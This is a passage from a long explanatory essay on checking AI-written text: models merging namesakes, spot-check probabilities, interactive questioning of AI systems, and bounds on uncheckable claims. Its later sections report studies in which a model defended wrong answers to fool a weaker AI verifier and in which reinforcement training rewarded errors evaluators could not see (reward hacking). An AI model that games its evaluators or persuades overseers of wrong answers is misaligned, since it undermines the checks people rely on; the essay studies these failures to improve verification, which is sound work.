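Llama beat Tulu on FActScore because it was good at copying sentences from the passages, but it was worse at distinguishing people with the same name. Chiang and Lee interpret the gap between a model's FActScore and D-FActScore as its tendency to mix people up. That probably overstates the problem, because D-FActScore also rejects a true fact about the right person if it appears only on another Wikipedia page. This may explain much of ChatGPT's gap, since ChatGPT rarely merged different people. However, Llama's gap was only 9 points when scored automatically, compared with 16 when scored by annotators.

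D-FActScore also needs a source that is already sorted by person. Wikipedia has a separate page for each person, but on the open web somebody must work out which pages describe the same individual, and can make the same mistake as the writer. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) reports that a program deciding which names referred to the same thing wrongly merged GSettings, which Linux applications use to handle their settings, with dconf, which stores them.

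### Why perfect citations do not prevent it

Suppose the Hanley biography cites the swimmer's page for the birth and the football page for the death. Both citations are then correct, and the only error is that "he" refers to two men. Rewriting each claim to make sense on its own doesn't help, because the program replaces "he" with "Dick Hanley", which is the name of both men. Chiang and Lee could only argue this point in principle, because they had no set of nearly perfect citations to examine. The citations in their experiment supported only 55 to 73% of the sentences.

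Fusion is easier to detect when the names differ. LG München I (2026), a judgment by a regional court in Munich, concerns two publishers that Google's AI Overview had associated with other companies' alleged subscription traps and dubious bills. The court found that none of the pages the Overview linked to made this connection. The first source listed, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publishers.

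Google argued that readers could check the links themselves. The court answered that the overview made new statements by combining information from different websites, and that Google could have compared those statements with the pages. The court prohibited most of the statements, though Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). Later overviews included a warning not to confuse one of the publishers with the dubious company.

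### Findings, causes and the order of events

Deep research agents, which search many documents and write a report, can attach a finding to the wrong study. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes how ChemCrow, an AI agent for chemistry, planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials. A program that checks a report claim by claim can catch this error if it keeps the source in the claim. For example, if a report wrongly says that a particular team ran a reaction at 80 °C, the team's paper will not support the claim. But if the program shortens the claim to "the reaction runs at 80 °C", it may find support in another paper and miss the error.

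A text can also join two true facts with a false causal link. Chiang and Lee give the example of a claim that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. D-FActScore was not designed to catch this kind of error.

Changing the order of events can suggest a false cause without the word "because". Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested this with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A language model split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model retold the story as if the events had happened in the new order. In one story, Mike was violent before he and Amy broke up and she went out with John. The shuffled version puts the violence after the outing, which suggests that the outing provoked it.

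Zheng and colleagues measured how often a checker gave the true summary a higher score than a shuffled one, so guessing would succeed 50% of the time. FActScore managed 50.5%. GPT-4o-mini got 64.2% when it compared the whole summary with the source. Their own method, DoveScore, got 65.3%. It multiplies the share of supported events by an order score:

order score = 1 − (pairs of events in the wrong order / all pairs)

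Ten events form 45 pairs. If nine of them are in the wrong order, the order score is 0.8, so a story whose events are all supported scores 80% instead of 100%. In the hardest set, only 5 to 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order, and DoveScore, at 57.9%, did little better than guessing.

A shuffled story that puts the violence after the outing makes a false claim about when the violence happened, although Zheng and colleagues describe the shuffled stories as composed entirely of true statements. FActScore misses that claim because splitting the text removes it, just as it removes the causal link in the Chuck Norris example.

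### How often models make the error

*Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization* (Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues, 2019) measured a similar error in five summarization programs. People judged summary sentences that each combined two sentences from a news article, and rated 38.3% of them unfaithful to the article. The rate for human-written summaries was 11.6%, which suggests that some of the judgments were too strict or wrong.

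When a program put two pieces of similar length side by side, 83% of the results were faithful, compared with only 53% when it replaced a pronoun or description with one from the other sentence. The second method carries the same risk as merging two people who share a name, because the program can match "he" to the wrong person.

In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), a small 2024 model joined separate claims into biographies. The biographies would have been entirely accurate if the splitting and joining had been faithful, but they were 94.4% and 92.7% accurate in two tests. The researchers examined 20 samples with errors and blamed the joining for five. This suggests joining claims is fairly safe when they all concern one known person.

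There seems to be no comparable measurement of how often the models of 2025 and 2026 merge different people into one. The MacIsaac and Munich cases show that a widely used product still made the error, but not how often. *From Fluent to Verifiable* cites a finding that 40 to 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the research agent, but the inaccurate ones include every kind of unsupported claim, not only merged people. Chiang and Lee's figures would overstate the rate for ordinary biographies, even those written by models of that period, because they chose only names that several people share.

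### Common facts that crowd out rare ones

One explanation for fusion is that models confuse a rare fact with a common one that resembles it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, mention a model that was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and named Kim Jong Un. To test the idea, they trained models on artificial data without any false statements. Pairs of statements shared most of their words but had different answers, and one kind was 2 to 100 times as common as the other. The error rate followed

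R = α log(P / P₀)

P is the ratio of the frequent kind to the rare kind, and α and P₀ are constants. R is the rate at which the model wrongly gives the common answer to the rare question, divided by the rate at which it gives that answer where it is correct. Each doubling of P therefore adds the same amount to R. The error also became more frequent when the distinguishing detail was a smaller part of the sentence, so namesakes who differ only by a middle initial may be especially prone to it. Larger models did worse, but the largest had 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than leading models have now.

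Evidence from more ordinary use is weaker. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), about 40 to 70% of the people or things that models wrongly named were more popular than the correct answer, but that could easily be true of about half of them even if popularity made no difference. When Chiang and Lee's models wrote about only one of several namesakes, they chose the one with the most-viewed page 45 to 55% of the time, which is close to chance if there were two candidates. Overshadowing also fits the MacIsaac case poorly, since the AI text attributed the other man's convictions to the famous one.

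### Tracing a passage to its training text

If a passage combines material from different documents, finding those documents may help. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. Within each sentence of an answer, the tool finds the longest word sequences that also appear exactly in the training data. It keeps those with the rarest words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance. Searching 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 4.5 seconds per answer.

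For a fused biography, the tool might show that the birth date appears in a document about a swimmer and the date of death in one about a football coach. But it misses paraphrases, and a common phrase may match documents unrelated to the claim. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document doesn't prove what caused the output and isn't evidence that it is true. They did not test how well the tool exposes fusion. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) uses a similar program that can also search for an entire answer. Both tools need an index of the training data, which the developers of most leading chatbots do not publish.

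### Checks that need no expertise

The quickest check is to search the cited page for the subject's name. This would have exposed the Munich error, but it fails when two people share a name. The reader then needs to check whether a second identifying detail, such as an occupation or date of birth, appears on the same page as the doubtful claim. A Wikipedia disambiguation page can show that namesakes exist, but only if they are well known enough to be listed.

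A reader can also ask which source gives both details about the same person. For Halvik, that would be a document stating that the keeper of the Skarn light left the notebooks. If the AI system offers one page about the keeper and another about the notebooks, the link between them is still unsupported. The same question works for causes, because separate sources for two events don't show that one led to the other. For a research finding, the reader can open the cited study and look for the exact catalyst, dose or group of patients. This takes little expertise unless the study uses a different name for the same thing.

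Comparing dates and places sometimes shows that an account is impossible, for example when a man is said to have kept a remote lighthouse every night while teaching at a university on the mainland. This check would have caught neither of Chiang and Lee's examples, because a man born in 1936 can die in 1970, and an explorer raised in England can go to an English grammar school and study physics at Oxford. People who share a name, country and period are the easiest to confuse, and combining their details is the least likely to produce a contradiction.

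Asking for a single source can also lead a reader to reject something true. Historians often compare handwriting, addresses or relatives to establish that two records concern the same man, and they may be the first to connect them. If Halvik was both the keeper and the mathematician, there may be no older record of it, and the reader would have to examine the argument that they were the same man. A single source can also be wrong, especially if its author copied the combination from an AI summary.

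## What a passed spot check shows about the rest of a text

Looking up a date or a namesake takes only a few minutes, but a long text has many claims. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used a set of checking tools on data-driven articles and reached a verdict on an average of 6 claims each in sessions of about 24 minutes. At that rate, checking a text with 40 claims would take more than two and a half hours. Most readers will check a handful and, if those are right, accept the rest. Suppose for now that the reader could check any claim but doesn't have time to check them all.

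### The chance that a bad text passes

In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) work out what such a spot check shows. The reader picks b of a text's n claims at random, checks each one correctly, and passes the text if the evidence supports all of them. They call a text reliable if it has no false or unsupported claims, so a reliable text always passes. An unreliable text has f such claims and passes only if the reader picks none of them.

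There are C(n, b) ways to choose b claims from n, all equally likely, and C(n − f, b) of them avoid every false claim. The chance that the unreliable text passes is therefore

q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

For example, suppose a text has 40 claims, two of them false, and a reader checks five at random. The first claim checked is true with probability 38/40. If it is, the second is true with probability 37/39, and so on down to 34/36 for the fifth. The product is about 0.76, so the reader misses both errors about three times out of four.

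But the reader wants to know how likely a text is to be reliable given that it passed, which Bańka and Chudziak call the predictive value of a pass. If p is the probability that the text is reliable before the check, Bayes' rule gives

predictive value = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Imagine 200 texts of 40 claims each, of which 100 are reliable and 100 contain two false claims. If a reader checks five random claims in each text, all of the reliable texts pass, and so do about 76 of the others. Of the roughly 176 texts that pass, 100 are reliable, so passing the check raises the probability that a text is reliable from 50% to about 57%.

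A pass multiplies the odds that the text is reliable by 1/q, just as an expert's agreement multiplies the odds on a hypothesis in Goldman's calculation. Here 1/q is only 1.31, so if 90% of a system's texts are reliable, a text that passes has a 92% chance of being reliable. After such a small check, most of the reader's confidence still has to come from p, in practice the system's track record.

Whether a predictive value of 57% is high enough depends on the stakes. If a reader gains V by accepting a reliable text and loses L by accepting an unreliable one, accepting is worthwhile when the predictive value is at least L / (V + L). A reader who would lose four times as much from an unreliable text as they would gain from a reliable one therefore needs a predictive value of at least 80%.

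A text much worse than the one in this example can also pass. If 17 of its 40 claims were false, five random checks would miss all of them about one time in twenty.

### Padding with true claims

The table applies the two formulas to texts of different lengths, assuming that p = 0.5 and that an unreliable text contains two false claims. The last two columns show how many claims the reader must check for a pass to raise the probability that the text is reliable to 0.8 or 0.9.

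| Claims in the text | Bad text passes five checks | Predictive value of a pass | Checks needed for 0.8 | Checks needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 0.82 | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 55% | 0.64 | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 76% | 0.57 | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 88% | 0.53 | 40 | 53 |

In an experiment, Bańka and Chudziak got almost the same values as the formula for 10 and 80 claims. They assembled artificial texts from claims in two fact-checking datasets, FEVEROUS and FEVER, and simulated 20 spot checks on each text. The agreement is unsurprising, because the simulation picked claims at random and looked up their known verdicts, as the formula describes. The experiment confirms the algebra but is not evidence about texts that AI systems write.

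The fall from 0.82 to 0.53 comes entirely from adding true claims. Each added claim makes the same five checks less likely to hit an error. Reliable texts always passed anyway, so only unreliable texts pass more often, which makes a pass weaker evidence. In the experiment, the share of texts that passed rose from 61% at 10 claims to 94% at 80, although half of all texts were unreliable throughout. A library that tracked only its pass rate might think its texts had improved.

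If two of the seven claims extracted from the Halvik passage are false and a reader checks three at random, the passage passes 29% of the time. If the writer adds 13 claims such as "Skarn is an island" and "an island is surrounded by water", the passage passes 72% of the time, and the predictive value of a pass drops from 0.78 to 0.58. *Core* (2024) raises a similar concern that a model might inflate automatic scores such as FActScore with obvious or repeated facts. A reader can counter this by striking out trivial and repeated claims before choosing which to check.

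A model usually makes more mistakes when it writes more, so longer texts are not always padded in this sense. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) lists three possible reasons: early errors may lead to later ones, the model has more preceding text to process, and it may run out of facts it can state reliably. When Bańka and Chudziak made 20% of the claims in a bad text false at every length, the predictive value fell only from 0.82 to 0.76. The steep fall applies to texts whose additional claims are nearly all true, which include both padded texts and texts from very accurate models.

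### When the choice is not random

Professional fact-checkers choose claims that seem worth checking, for example because they could harm people. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) warns that this limits what their verdicts show about claims in general. A hurried reader may instead choose whatever is easiest to look up. If the reader would never choose either of the two false claims in the 40-claim text, the text is certain to pass, so the probability that it is reliable stays at 50%.

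Checking suspicious claims can work better than checking random ones, but only if the suspicion is well founded. If a reader knew that any errors had to be among ten particular claims, they could check five of those, and a pass would be worth 0.82, the same as in a text with only ten claims. Readers' impressions are seldom that reliable, and a model's confidence may not help either. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models on long tasks with exactly one right answer, such as multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). Within a single answer, many of the models gave a correct item a higher confidence score than a wrong one only 45 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

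Accuracy can also depend on where a claim appears in the text. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 small models five related questions in one prompt. The models got the first question right 51% of the time and the fifth only 30%. A reader who checks only the opening paragraph may therefore be sampling the most accurate part of the text. Numbering the claims and choosing which to check with a random number generator avoids this.

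### When the checker makes mistakes

Suppose a reader who checks a false claim recognizes it as false only 70% of the time. A 40-claim text with two errors then passes five checks 83% of the time, compared with 76% if the reader recognized every false claim they checked. If the text was equally likely to have no errors or two, a pass raises the probability that it has none from 0.50 to 0.55. Even if the reader checked all 40 claims, they would miss both errors 9% of the time.

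The reader may also reject true claims. At a rate of 5% per claim, a completely reliable text survives five checks 77% of the time, but it survives a check of all 40 claims only 13% of the time. A rule that rejects the whole text after one failure is then too harsh for a long check, and the reader should look again at any claim that fails. (Both error rates can be estimated by planting claims whose verdicts are already known.)

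### When errors come in groups

Bańka and Chudziak note that real texts may contain correlated errors, which their experiment left out. If the reader picks claims at random, correlation does not change q, because two false claims are equally easy to miss whether they are next to each other or far apart. Correlation still matters because it affects how many errors a bad text is likely to have.

How much a passed spot check shows depends on how a system's errors are distributed. Suppose two systems write texts of 40 claims and average one false claim per text. The first puts two errors in half of its texts, the second puts ten errors in a tenth of its texts, and their other texts have none. Five successful checks raise the probability that a text is error-free from 50% to 57% for the first system and from 90% to 98% for the second. The second system's texts with ten errors would pass all five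 checks only 22% of the time. A failed check means that one more error remains in the first system's text, but nine more remain in the second's.

Errors in model answers tend to come in groups. The models that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues tested were right about 45% of the time just after a right answer but only 24% of the time after three wrong answers in a row. This is probably partly due to gaps in their knowledge of a subject, which would make several related answers wrong. Amit and colleagues found that early errors can also cause later ones. In a simple task of translating DNA letters, a model made more mistakes when they corrupted the earlier part of its answer and had it continue. Across their tasks, when 15% of the preceding items were wrong, only about half of the following items were right.

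So a pass may be stronger evidence than the two-error example suggests when a model either knows a subject well or gets much of it wrong. It is weakest when an otherwise good text contains one or two isolated mistakes.

### Checking the most consequential claims first

The formula counts a text as unreliable whether it gets a drug dose or a publication year wrong. Treating errors alike can hide serious ones. For *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) collected long answers to questions with a single correct answer and had a model change the most important piece of information in each. In one answer, the model changed the tribe of the Native American leader Geronimo from "Apache" to "Sioux". The average FActScore fell only from 82.6% to 76.6%.

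The original answers contained about 22 claims on average, and a language model rated about four of them as vital to the question. Five random checks would include any particular claim only 23% of the time, but a reader who starts with the four vital claims is sure to check the answer itself. Choosing which claims to check first is harder for open-ended requests. In biographies and similar texts, the model rated about 11 of 29 claims as vital, and Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether, for example, a person's birthplace matters more than their occupation. The reader's purpose can settle that. Someone studying Halvik's mathematics should start with the notebooks, and a historian of lighthouses with the staff register.

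Accountants have rules for combining the two approaches. *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees audits of American public companies, allows auditors to select important or suspicious items but warns that the results "cannot be projected to the entire population". Its companion standard, *AS 2315*, tells auditors to examine every item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling, then sample from the rest.

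A reader with time to check ten of a text's 40 claims could check the four most consequential and six chosen at random from the other 36. If two of those 36 are wrong, the six random checks will miss both 69% of the time. Ten random checks across the whole text would miss both 56% of the time. The reader is therefore less likely to catch a minor error, but will know whether the four claims that matter most are correct, assuming the checks are accurate.

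Checking claims from a text, however they are chosen, won't reveal what the text leaves out. *AS 2315* makes the same point about accounts. To find missing sales, an auditor has to start from a source such as the shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the books. A reader of medical advice could likewise start from the warnings on the drug's leaflet and look for each one in the text. This is worth some of the reader's time because omissions accounted for most of the lost accuracy in the audit of Google's AI Overviews.

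### Review as an interactive proof

A reader can often question the AI system as well as check its text. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyzes this using the computer science theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who asks questions and checks the answers. The paper replaces the classical theory's verifier, an algorithm that never makes a mistake, with a fallible person.

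In the paper's main example, an AI system proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Suppose a speaker, Lee, gives the keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. An organizer who compares those two entries will see the conflict without reviewing the whole schedule, but it is difficult to know which entries to compare.

The organizer therefore lists every requirement that a conflict-free schedule must meet. For ten sessions, there are 100. Ten are that each session fits the availability of its speakers and room. The other 90 come from the 45 pairs of sessions, since each pair must not clash over a room or over a speaker. In each round, the organizer picks one requirement at random, asks the AI system for the relevant records, and compares them with the originals. The organizer rejects the schedule after a single failure.

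If there is a conflict, a random pick finds it with a probability of at least 1/100, whatever the system answers. A conflicting schedule therefore passes a correctly executed check with a probability of at most 0.99. Call this limit q₁, and let c be the lowest probability that the organizer carries out a check correctly. Allowing for slips, the limit for one check becomes

1 − c(1 − q₁)

With c = 0.9, this limit is 0.991. The organizer multiplies these limits after each passed check and accepts the schedule when the product is at or below a chosen level, such as 5%. The probability of ever accepting a schedule with a conflict is then at most that level, even if the system adapts its answers to the questions.

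That guarantee applies to schedules with conflicts, so it is comparable to q and not to the predictive value of a pass. If half of all schedules have conflicts and the organizer accepts every schedule without conflicts, an accepted schedule is free of conflicts at least 95% of the time.

Reaching 5% takes 332 passed checks, more than the 100 requirements, because random picks can repeat, there may be only one conflict to find, and the organizer sometimes makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that checking every requirement once, without mistakes, would settle the question. An organizer with time for only 20 random checks could never accept under this rule.

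### Why each check both protects and costs

The organizer can make two kinds of error, accepting a schedule that has a conflict and rejecting one that has none. Each additional check reduces the chance of false acceptance, because a conflict would have to go undetected one more time. But it also raises the chance of rejecting a good schedule, because the AI system may cite the wrong record or the organizer may misread a correct one.

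If the system answers adequately with probability at least a, and the organizer is right with probability c, a good schedule survives m checks with probability at least (ac)^m. With a perfect system and an organizer who is right 90% of the time, this lower bound is about 12% after 20 checks and practically zero after 332. The true chance of accepting a good schedule may be higher, since some mistakes do no harm.

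Small checks work much better when each one is likely to expose an error. Zhang and colleagues also consider a person who must decide whether an AI system has multiplied two matrices correctly. In a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, the person multiplies both the original matrices and the claimed product by a random list of zeros and ones, then compares the results. A wrong product fails each test at least half the time. The targets are to accept at most 5% of wrong products and at least 90% of right ones. The person's total effort is fixed, so doing more checks leaves less effort for each.

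| Checks | Wrong products accepted, at most | Right products accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.5% | 92.9% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 86.6% |

Only five checks are guaranteed to meet both targets. With the same total effort, a person who redoes the whole multiplication could accept up to 6.2% of wrong products, because one long calculation leaves more room for mistakes. But these human error rates come from an assumed relation between effort, mental load and accuracy, not from measurement. When Zhang and colleagues halved the assumed load of the full multiplication, redoing it also met both targets.

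### Why clarifying questions are not evidence

The organizer might ask why the keynote comes before the panel. The system can give a sensible answer whether or not Lee is double-booked, so the answer does not change the odds that the schedule is sound. In the formula, a bad schedule passes this question with probability 1, so asking it uses up a round without changing the product.

An answer can still be useful if it draws attention to something suspicious, which the organizer can then check against the records. But the system's answers influence which questions come next, so a misleading system could steer the organizer away from the conflict. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest reserving a fixed share of rounds for random picks. The guarantee counts only the protection from those picks, so if one round in five is random, the organizer needs 1,663 passed checks instead of 332.

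### Simulations without people

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a language model took the human's place. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 198 difficult science questions from the GPQA Diamond test, and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned it and decided whether to accept each answer. Haiku accepted 67% of the initially correct answers unchanged and 15% of the initially wrong ones. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 6% of cases, or 9% when they also told Sonnet that it was facing a smaller model.

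On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the same verifier accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, so an accepted answer was no more likely to be right than any other, and perhaps less likely. A stronger pair of models did better on these questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, verifying answers from GPT-5.5, accepted 37% of the wrong ones and 74% of the right ones.

These verifiers chose their own questions, didn't sample randomly from a complete list, and followed no rule about how much evidence was enough. The results therefore don't test the guarantee or measure how often people make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues propose comparing people who review a claim in one pass, people who make small checks with all the evidence in front of them, and people who make small checks but have to ask the system for the evidence. The comparison would show whether talking to the system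 helps at all, which is an open question because at least one check, the matrix test, works just as well on a finished answer.

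## From checkable claims to uncheckable ones

The formulas for spot checks assume that the reader could have picked any claim in the text. But a reader of the Halvik passage might confirm his dates, his years of service and the location of his notebooks, then run out of sources. Whether the reader can infer anything from those four true claims about the other three (the letter, the coffee and the proof) depends on why the reader can't check those three.

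### When checkable claims are a fair sample

The accuracy of checkable claims is good evidence about uncheckable ones when the reason a claim can't be checked is unrelated to whether it is true. For example, suppose a flood had destroyed half of the lighthouse authority's files at random. The claims that could be checked against the surviving files would be a fair guide to the rest, because the flood would have been no more likely to destroy the files on which the writer had made mistakes than any others.

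Claims that are harder to check are usually also more likely to be wrong. A language model learns from documents, so a subject with few documents is hard both for the model to learn and for the reader to check. In the overshadowing experiments, models made more mistakes about a fact the rarer it was relative to a similar fact. Private events are an extreme case. If nobody wrote down how Halvik drank his coffee, no model could have learned it, and the sentence could be true only by luck. Difficult inferences have a similar problem, because each step is something the reader has to check and a place where the model can make a mistake.

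Some uncheckable claims are probably as reliable as the checkable ones. A reader may be unable to open an article because it costs $40, but the model may have learned from it. It therefore helps to ask whether the obstacle that keeps the reader from checking a claim would also have kept the model from learning it. The reader can also judge an uncheckable claim by checking claims that are similarly obscure. If the staff register has the dates of an obscure assistant keeper, whether the text gets them right is a better guide to the claim about the letter than whether it gets Halvik's own dates right.

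### Bounds that need no assumption about the undecided claims

Let S, R and D be the shares of claims that a check finds supported, refuted and undecided. If those verdicts are correct, the share of true claims, T, satisfies

S ≤ T ≤ S + D

T equals S if every undecided claim is false, and S + D if every one is true. In the Halvik passage, with four supported claims and three undecided ones, T is between 57% and 100%. Only settling undecided claims can narrow the range.

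Some researchers instead report S / (S + R), the share of supported claims among those the evidence either supports or contradicts. For Halvik, this share is 100%. It equals T only if the evidence is as likely to contradict a false claim as to support a true one.

### A million articles from memory

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, write roughly a million encyclopedia articles without looking anything up. It began with the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote about suitable subjects linked from its earlier articles. Another model extracted up to ten claims from each article in a sample and compared them with Wikipedia's page on the same subject. Subjects tended to be more obscure the more links they were from Bush. The last column applies the bounds.

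| Links from the first article | Subjects with a Wikipedia page | Supported | Refuted | Undecided | Range for true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 94–98% |
| 2 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% | 85–99% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% | 80–99% |
| 4 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% | 73–99% |
| 5 | 55.5% | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% | 69–99% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% | 56–99% |

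The first row covers only ten articles, and each of the others is based on a sample of 200 subjects. The verdicts leave out subjects that have no Wikipedia page. If their claims count as undecided, the range at six links widens to 29–99%.

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that "the model is not asserting more falsehoods at depth" and that the model has knowledge the evidence doesn't cover. They are more cautious in the abstract of a companion paper, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), where they leave open whether the undecided claims are knowledge or plausible inventions.

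The cautious version is right. The checking model could mark a claim as refuted only if the evidence contained a statement that contradicted it. That is a sensible rule, but it means that the refuted share depends on Wikipedia as well as on the writer. Let a be the chance that the evidence supports a true claim and b the chance that it contradicts a false one. Then

S = T × a

R = (1 − T) × b

There are two equations and three unknowns, so very different values of T fit the same verdicts. Out of 1,000 claims at six links, about 560 are supported, 10 refuted and 430 undecided. The table shows two of the possibilities.

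| | If 10 of the undecided claims are false | If half of the undecided claims are false |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 980 | 775 |
| False claims | 20 | 225 |
| True claims that Wikipedia supports | 57% | 72% |
| False claims that Wikipedia contradicts | 50% | 4% |

Whether the 4% looks too low depends on the kind of error. Wikipedia will often contradict a wrong founding date because it gives the right one, but it will rarely include a statement that a society never held an invented meeting.

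The steady refuted share doesn't show that errors stayed rare either. If 4% of claims were false at one link and Wikipedia contradicted half of those, the refuted share would be 2%. If 20% were false at six links and Wikipedia contradicted one in twenty of those, the refuted share would be 1%, even though errors were five times as common.

One comparison in the study suggests that some of the undecided claims are false. On 1,000 subjects that three models had all written about, the same Wikipedia evidence supported 88.6% of GPT-5 mini's claims but only 79.1% of those from Llama 3.3, an older Meta model. Refuted claims explain only part of the gap. Llama may have chosen more obscure details, but a model with more refuted claims is unlikely to also know more facts that Wikipedia lacks.

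A direct test would be to take a random sample of undecided claims and look for better sources, such as archives and specialist books. Suppose that, of 100 undecided claims at six links, 70 proved true, 10 proved false and 20 remained undecided. Apart from sampling error, the range for the share of all claims that are true would narrow from 56–99% to 86–95%. If instead 10 proved true and 70 proved false, the range would narrow to 60–69%.

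In Saeed and Razniewski's example of such a search, Wikipedia left six of ten claims about a computational linguistics conference undecided, and a set of selected websites supported five of those six. But the example is a single page from a demonstration, and the conference is well documented online. The study's human reviewer saw only the evidence that the checking model had used, so the reviewer could agree that this evidence left a claim undecided but could not determine whether the claim was true.

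### Investment memos with the sources supplied

Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, studied texts whose writers did have sources. They gave four AI systems the official filings of 30 companies for 12 quarters and told them to use nothing else. The systems wrote 1,440 memos, and a program compared 77,272 claims from them with the filings. The table leaves out claims that the program classed as unsuitable for factual checking.

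| Writer | Fully supported | Partly supported | Unresolved | Refuted | Range for true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 58.6% | 32.8% | 6.4% | 2.2% | 59–98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.7% | 46.4% | 11.5% | 1.4% | 41–99% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.7% | 39.3% | 8.8% | 1.3% | 51–99% |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 49.3% | 41.9% | 7.5% | 1.3% | 49–99% |

The ranges are about as wide as those for LLMpedia's most obscure subjects, but here most of the width comes from partly supported claims, in which the program confirmed the main point but not every figure or qualification. An undecided claim also means something different here, because GPT-5 mini could write things that Wikipedia lacks, whereas a memo was supposed to contain only what the filings support. Either the claim is not fully grounded in the filings, even if it is true, or the program failed to find the right passage. Luo and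 colleagues saw examples of the latter, including a quarterly figure that the program had compared with full-year evidence.

Human reviewers confirmed 188 of 200 "refuted" verdicts. The paper leaves blanks for the results of the same audit of supported claims, so the lower end of each range is less certain than the upper end.

Few claims were refuted, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one refuted claim. Codex's errors were clustered, with about three in each affected memo. If they had been independent, about 68% of its memos would have contained at least one. Memos with no refuted claims may still contain errors, because the average memo also had between three and five unresolved claims.

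Some unresolved claims may matter a great deal to an investor. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos found claims about events after the quarter in question stated as fact. The program tended to mark such claims as unresolved, even if a memo's whole outlook depended on them, because nothing in that quarter's filings contradicted them.

### How training can hide errors

Training can make uncheckable claims less reliable, regardless of how hard they are to know. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, an evaluator scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. If the evaluator approves a certain kind of false answer, training can make that kind more common too.

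Suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers are right, 20 contain errors that the evaluator can see, and 20 contain errors that it can't. If training removes the visible errors and leaves the other answers in the same proportion, 75 of every 100 answers will be right. The model has improved, but a quarter of its answers are still wrong, and the evaluator can't see any of the errors.

Accuracy can also fall while an evaluator's scores rise. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes an evaluator that approves every right answer and some wrong ones. If it approves a share p of all answers, and a share q of those are wrong, the share of right answers is p(1 − q). If p rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 40%, the share of right answers falls from 54% to 48%.

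Moya and colleagues prove that no program can tell from the training record alone, however detailed, whether all of the approved answers were right or some were wrong. The same approvals could occur in both cases, and training would then proceed identically. A program that reads only the record also cannot guarantee fewer approved errors without losing right answers.

The proof assumes that nobody has any other information about which answers are right. Checking some of the approved answers against the truth provides such information. In experiments by Moya and colleagues, a correction based on these checks led to fewer wrong answers being approved and more right answers. A few true answers may be enough. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on an AI evaluator's judgments eventually became much less accurate while its scores kept rising. Giving the evaluator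 the true answers to 1% of the questions prevented this drop in accuracy.

Errors can also move to aspects of an answer that nobody scores. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and scientific questions, using lists of criteria that a good answer should meet. A weak AI verifier decided which criteria each answer met, and a panel of three stronger models reviewed its decisions. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

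But even with the stronger verifier, training made the medical answers more complete and less accurate. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when it used the criteria, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when it judged overall quality without them. About 90% of the criteria's weight rewarded including something, and only about 9% rewarded correctness or avoiding unwanted content. The panel may have its own blind spots, so these figures show disagreement with better judges rather than a known number of errors.

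### Wrong answers that people approve

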